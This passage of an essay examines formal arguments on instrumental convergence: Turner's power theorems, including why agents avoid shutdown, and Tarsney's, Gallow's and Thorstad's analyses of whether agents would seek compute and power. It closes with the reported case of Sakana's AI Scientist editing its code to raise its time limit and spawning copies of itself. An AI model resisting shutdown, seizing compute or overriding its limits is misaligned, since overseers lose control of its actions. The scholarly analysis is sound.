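### Keeping options open

A better-known set of theorems comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose 2021 model Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises. The agent moves between the states of a Markov decision process and collects a reward in each. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

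((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [best total reward starting from s − reward in s itself],

where γ, the discount factor, says how much a reward keeps of its value when it comes one step later, and the average is over the rewards that the states might have. A state therefore has a lot of power if an agent there could do well under many different goals.

They then compare states by the futures that each makes possible. If, after some relabelling, one state offers all the futures of another plus others, it has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach, moving towards it is also optimal at least as often as moving towards the other state. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If it cares only about where it ends up, and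 the four final states have different rewards assigned at random, shutting down is best only a quarter of the time.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents which care enough about the distant future would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture is the part of their work that matters most for whether agents would seek computing power.

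### Power as a range of achievable lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general result than the earlier theorems, which assume particular kinds of goals or environments. Tarsney allows any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and any utility function over the final outcomes. An agent's plan produces a lottery, which gives a probability to each outcome. The agent's power is the range of lotteries it can produce by choosing different plans.

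Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utilities, and give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. A type of advantage is strictly convergent if a random agent is more likely than not to choose a position that has it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to choose such a position.

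A position can give an agent more power by offering every lottery that another position offers, plus at least one more. Tarsney proves that this advantage, called inclusion, is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, and for some utility functions one of them is the best available, but an agent with no use for them is indifferent. Suppose an agent can get outcome x or y from one position, and x, y or z from another. A third of the time z is its favourite, so it chooses the second position. Otherwise it is indifferent, and if it then tosses a coin, it ends up in the second position two times in three overall.

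The advantage is absolutely convergent if it extends in every direction, a condition Tarsney calls interiority. Suppose an agent can raise the probability of any one of three outcomes to 0.5, leaving 0.25 for each of the others. In a stronger position, it could raise any one of them to 0.6, leaving 0.2 for each of the others. Whatever the agent wants, the stronger position lets it move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So every agent with a preference among the outcomes prefers the stronger position and will accept some risk to reach it. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would accept any risk below 1 in 6 of ending up with nothing, because at 1 in 6 its expected value is (5/6) × 0.6 = 0.5, the same as in the weaker position.

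### Compute as a kind of power

Tarsney applies inclusion to information, whether from new evidence or from better reasoning about old evidence. As in Good's theorem, an agent can ignore free information, so getting it removes none of the lotteries available to the agent and may add some. Compute, like money and energy, might even give the stronger advantage if it makes the agent more effective at anything it might try to do. Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

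The bet on S shows how much if we replace its payoffs with coloured tokens. Action A gives a red token if S is true and nothing if S is false, and action B always gives a blue token. The agent's ranking of red, blue and nothing is random, with no ties. Before it knows whether S is true, it can have a blue token, an even chance of a red one, or nothing. If it could learn the answer without giving anything up, it could also get a lottery with even chances of red and blue.

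The answer benefits only an agent that prefers red to blue and blue to no token, which is one of the six possible rankings. An agent that likes blue best takes B whatever the answer, one that likes having no token best never acts, and one that likes red best and blue least takes A either way. The answer is strictly convergent in Tarsney's sense, since a random agent that tosses a coin when indifferent would accept it 7 times in 12. But if getting the answer had even a slight drawback that every agent minded, at most 1 agent in 6 would accept it.

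The computation has no value to the other five because it can't change their decision. Computing power looks useful for every goal only if we imagine an agent that will face many decisions, since some calculation is then likely to change one of them.

### Positions that power cannot rank

Inclusion and interiority rarely apply exactly, because acquiring something nearly always means giving up something else. An agent that spends its money on a computer gains some lotteries and loses the ones it could have bought with that money. Tarsney therefore tries a looser comparison, which counts one position as more powerful than another if it has the wider range of lotteries after some relabelling of the outcomes. Most of the result for inclusion then fails, because a random agent is sometimes no more likely to choose the more powerful position than the other one. For interiority, the agent is still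 more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

No comparison of this kind can rank every pair of positions. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two forms of influence over ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. The table shows what two agents would expect from each option.

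| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Promote one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad result, and the second wants a better chance of the one good result. Someone who doesn't know which kind of agent they face can't predict its choice.

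The ranking becomes useful again near the extreme. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that we can learn a lot from convergence about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, but may learn little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful agents can't hope for near-absolute power and pursuing power is very risky.

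### Valuing a thing and pursuing it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom too quickly infers what an agent would do from what would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because they would have to give up too much time for a small chance of success. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at that goal if it stopped to improve its mind. Extra options help an agent in Turner's and Tarsney's models, but they have a drawback for an agent that has to think, because more options take longer to consider.

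Gallow rejects the common reply that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that the downsides wouldn't matter. A downside, Gallow argues, is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might not want to pause its calculations to collect more matter.

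Whether that agent should take the break depends on how long it has left. If it wants as many digits as possible, has T steps remaining and can double its speed by stopping for t steps, it gains whenever

2(T − t) > T,

or when t is less than half of T. With a million steps left, it should be willing to stop for almost 500,000 of them. With ten steps left, it shouldn't stop for five. Gallow is right that the goal alone doesn't settle the matter, but for this goal a long enough future does.

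Gallow also draws desires at random, but assumes that every action has its own distinct consequences, which the agent may care about for their own sake. Getting a red token by luck and getting it after a long calculation are then different outcomes. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so the extra lotteries in Tarsney's examples no longer give an advantage. With three or more actions, it is somewhat more likely to choose one whose results are more certain. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of possible expected utilities for an action is proportional to

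√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible consequences. This is 1 for a certain result and 0.71 for a 50–50 gamble. A wider spread gives an action a better chance of being the best available, and also of being the worst. Gallow suggests that this could count against an agent's improving its own thinking, since it can't tell beforehand what it will choose once it is smarter.

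Even if an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two particular outcomes, we can still expect it to buy a computer. If buying one would let it reach any of nine outcomes, and not buying leads to a tenth, its favourite outcome will require the purchase nine times in ten. Gallow accepts a version of this argument, and finds that agents lean towards choices that allow more choices later, though this isn't always the same as seeking resources or power. In a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow said that it is hard to know which of these biases would outweigh the others in a given case, and invited critics to propose a better way of spreading probabilities over desires. Any such proposal would have to assume something about how agents get their goals.

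### From wanting more to taking everything

Thorstad separates the thesis into three claims of increasing strength: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, many agents would pursue it, and many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. The arguments for catastrophe depend on the third claim, but the evidence mostly supports the first. For example, Thorstad finds money useful and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

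Thorstad has two main objections to the way Turner and colleagues count goals. First, the count depends on how the model divides up the world. If the single shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts different sheep, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. Either adding such states is an easy solution to the problem, or counting states is a bad way to predict behaviour. Second, shuffling the rewards doesn't show how an agent came to have its own rewards. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her cross the road, but it isn't luck when a decent person helps.

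The objection about sheep doesn't affect Tarsney's results for inclusion and interiority, which compare the lotteries themselves and don't count outcomes. The objection about luck is harder to avoid, because training and design shape an AI system's goals, and Tarsney agrees that the paper doesn't show that real goals would resemble random draws. Thorstad is optimistic because language models understand moral instructions well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do over weeks of unsupervised work.

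### Agents that have to work out what they want

Much of this dispute comes from not knowing the agent's goal, and there is less to dispute when the goal is known to depend on a hard question. In the version of the bet with tokens, only one ranking in six gave an agent a reason to want the answer, but the original bet uses that ranking, with 1 above 0.6 and 0.6 above nothing. For an agent with this ranking, compute has a definite value, which it can compare with the price.

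Gallow's distinction still applies, since the agent should leave the compute alone if getting it takes too much time or carries too much risk. Thorstad's point about other values also applies. In the bet where S may be unsettleable, unlimited compute was worth at most 0.077. By the reasoning of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's last theorem, an agent that valued not taking other people's computers at more than 0.077 would leave them alone, however powerful the computers were. That is a fairly weak scruple, only about a thirteenth of the top prize. But if the agent had a hundred such questions and one theft served for all of them, it could gain up to 7.7, and the same scruple would no longer restrain it.

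An agent whose goal is defined by a long simulated deliberation, as Christiano described, has a further reason to want compute. Turner, Tarsney and Gallow all reason as observers who don't know which outcomes the agent prefers. This agent doesn't know either until it has thought more. It therefore has reason to keep its options open, as a random agent would on average, and it also needs compute to choose between them.

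Options and computing power are worth much more together than apart. Suppose each option's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent with only one option expects 0.5, and thinking can't help. With three options and no way to work out their values, it has to choose blindly and still expects 0.5. With three options and enough compute to evaluate them, it expects 0.75. Compute is therefore worth up to 0.25 to this agent before it commits irrevocably to an option, and nothing afterwards. The agent might also resist anyone who tried to close off its options while it was still thinking. All this assumes that the thinking would succeed, which such an agent can't be sure of.

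### A system that tried to extend its time limit

These arguments concern ideal agents, but there is some evidence from real ones. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported on the AI Scientist, a system that used existing language models to do machine-learning research. It had to think of an idea, write and run the code for an experiment, and write a paper on the results. The developers limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to change the code to allow more time instead of trying to make the experiments faster.

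This behaviour fits the value of computation (VOC). An experiment that stops halfway may yield nothing, so a little extra time can be worth a lot, and the system lost nothing by using more computing time. But a programming habit would produce the same behaviour. Language models learn from large amounts of code written by people, and programmers often deal with a timeout error by raising the limit. The behaviour also doesn't require a general tendency to seek computing power, since the system sought more time only when an experiment had failed for lack of it.

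Sakana described another run that fits the VOC much less well. The system changed its code so that the program kept starting new copies of itself until a person had to step in. The copies used more and more computing power without bringing the paper closer to completion, so their value was negative. This looks like a programming mistake, which makes a simple explanation of the time-limit case more plausible too.

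Developers could tell the two explanations apart by varying how much the extra time would help. A system guided by the VOC would leave the limit alone when a longer run couldn't change its conclusion, and would speed up its code when that took less effort than getting more time. A system acting out of habit would raise the limit in both cases. The runs that Sakana described show that an AI system can try to exceed its computing limits without being told to, but they don't include this comparison, so they are weak evidence that the system was weighing what the computation was worth.
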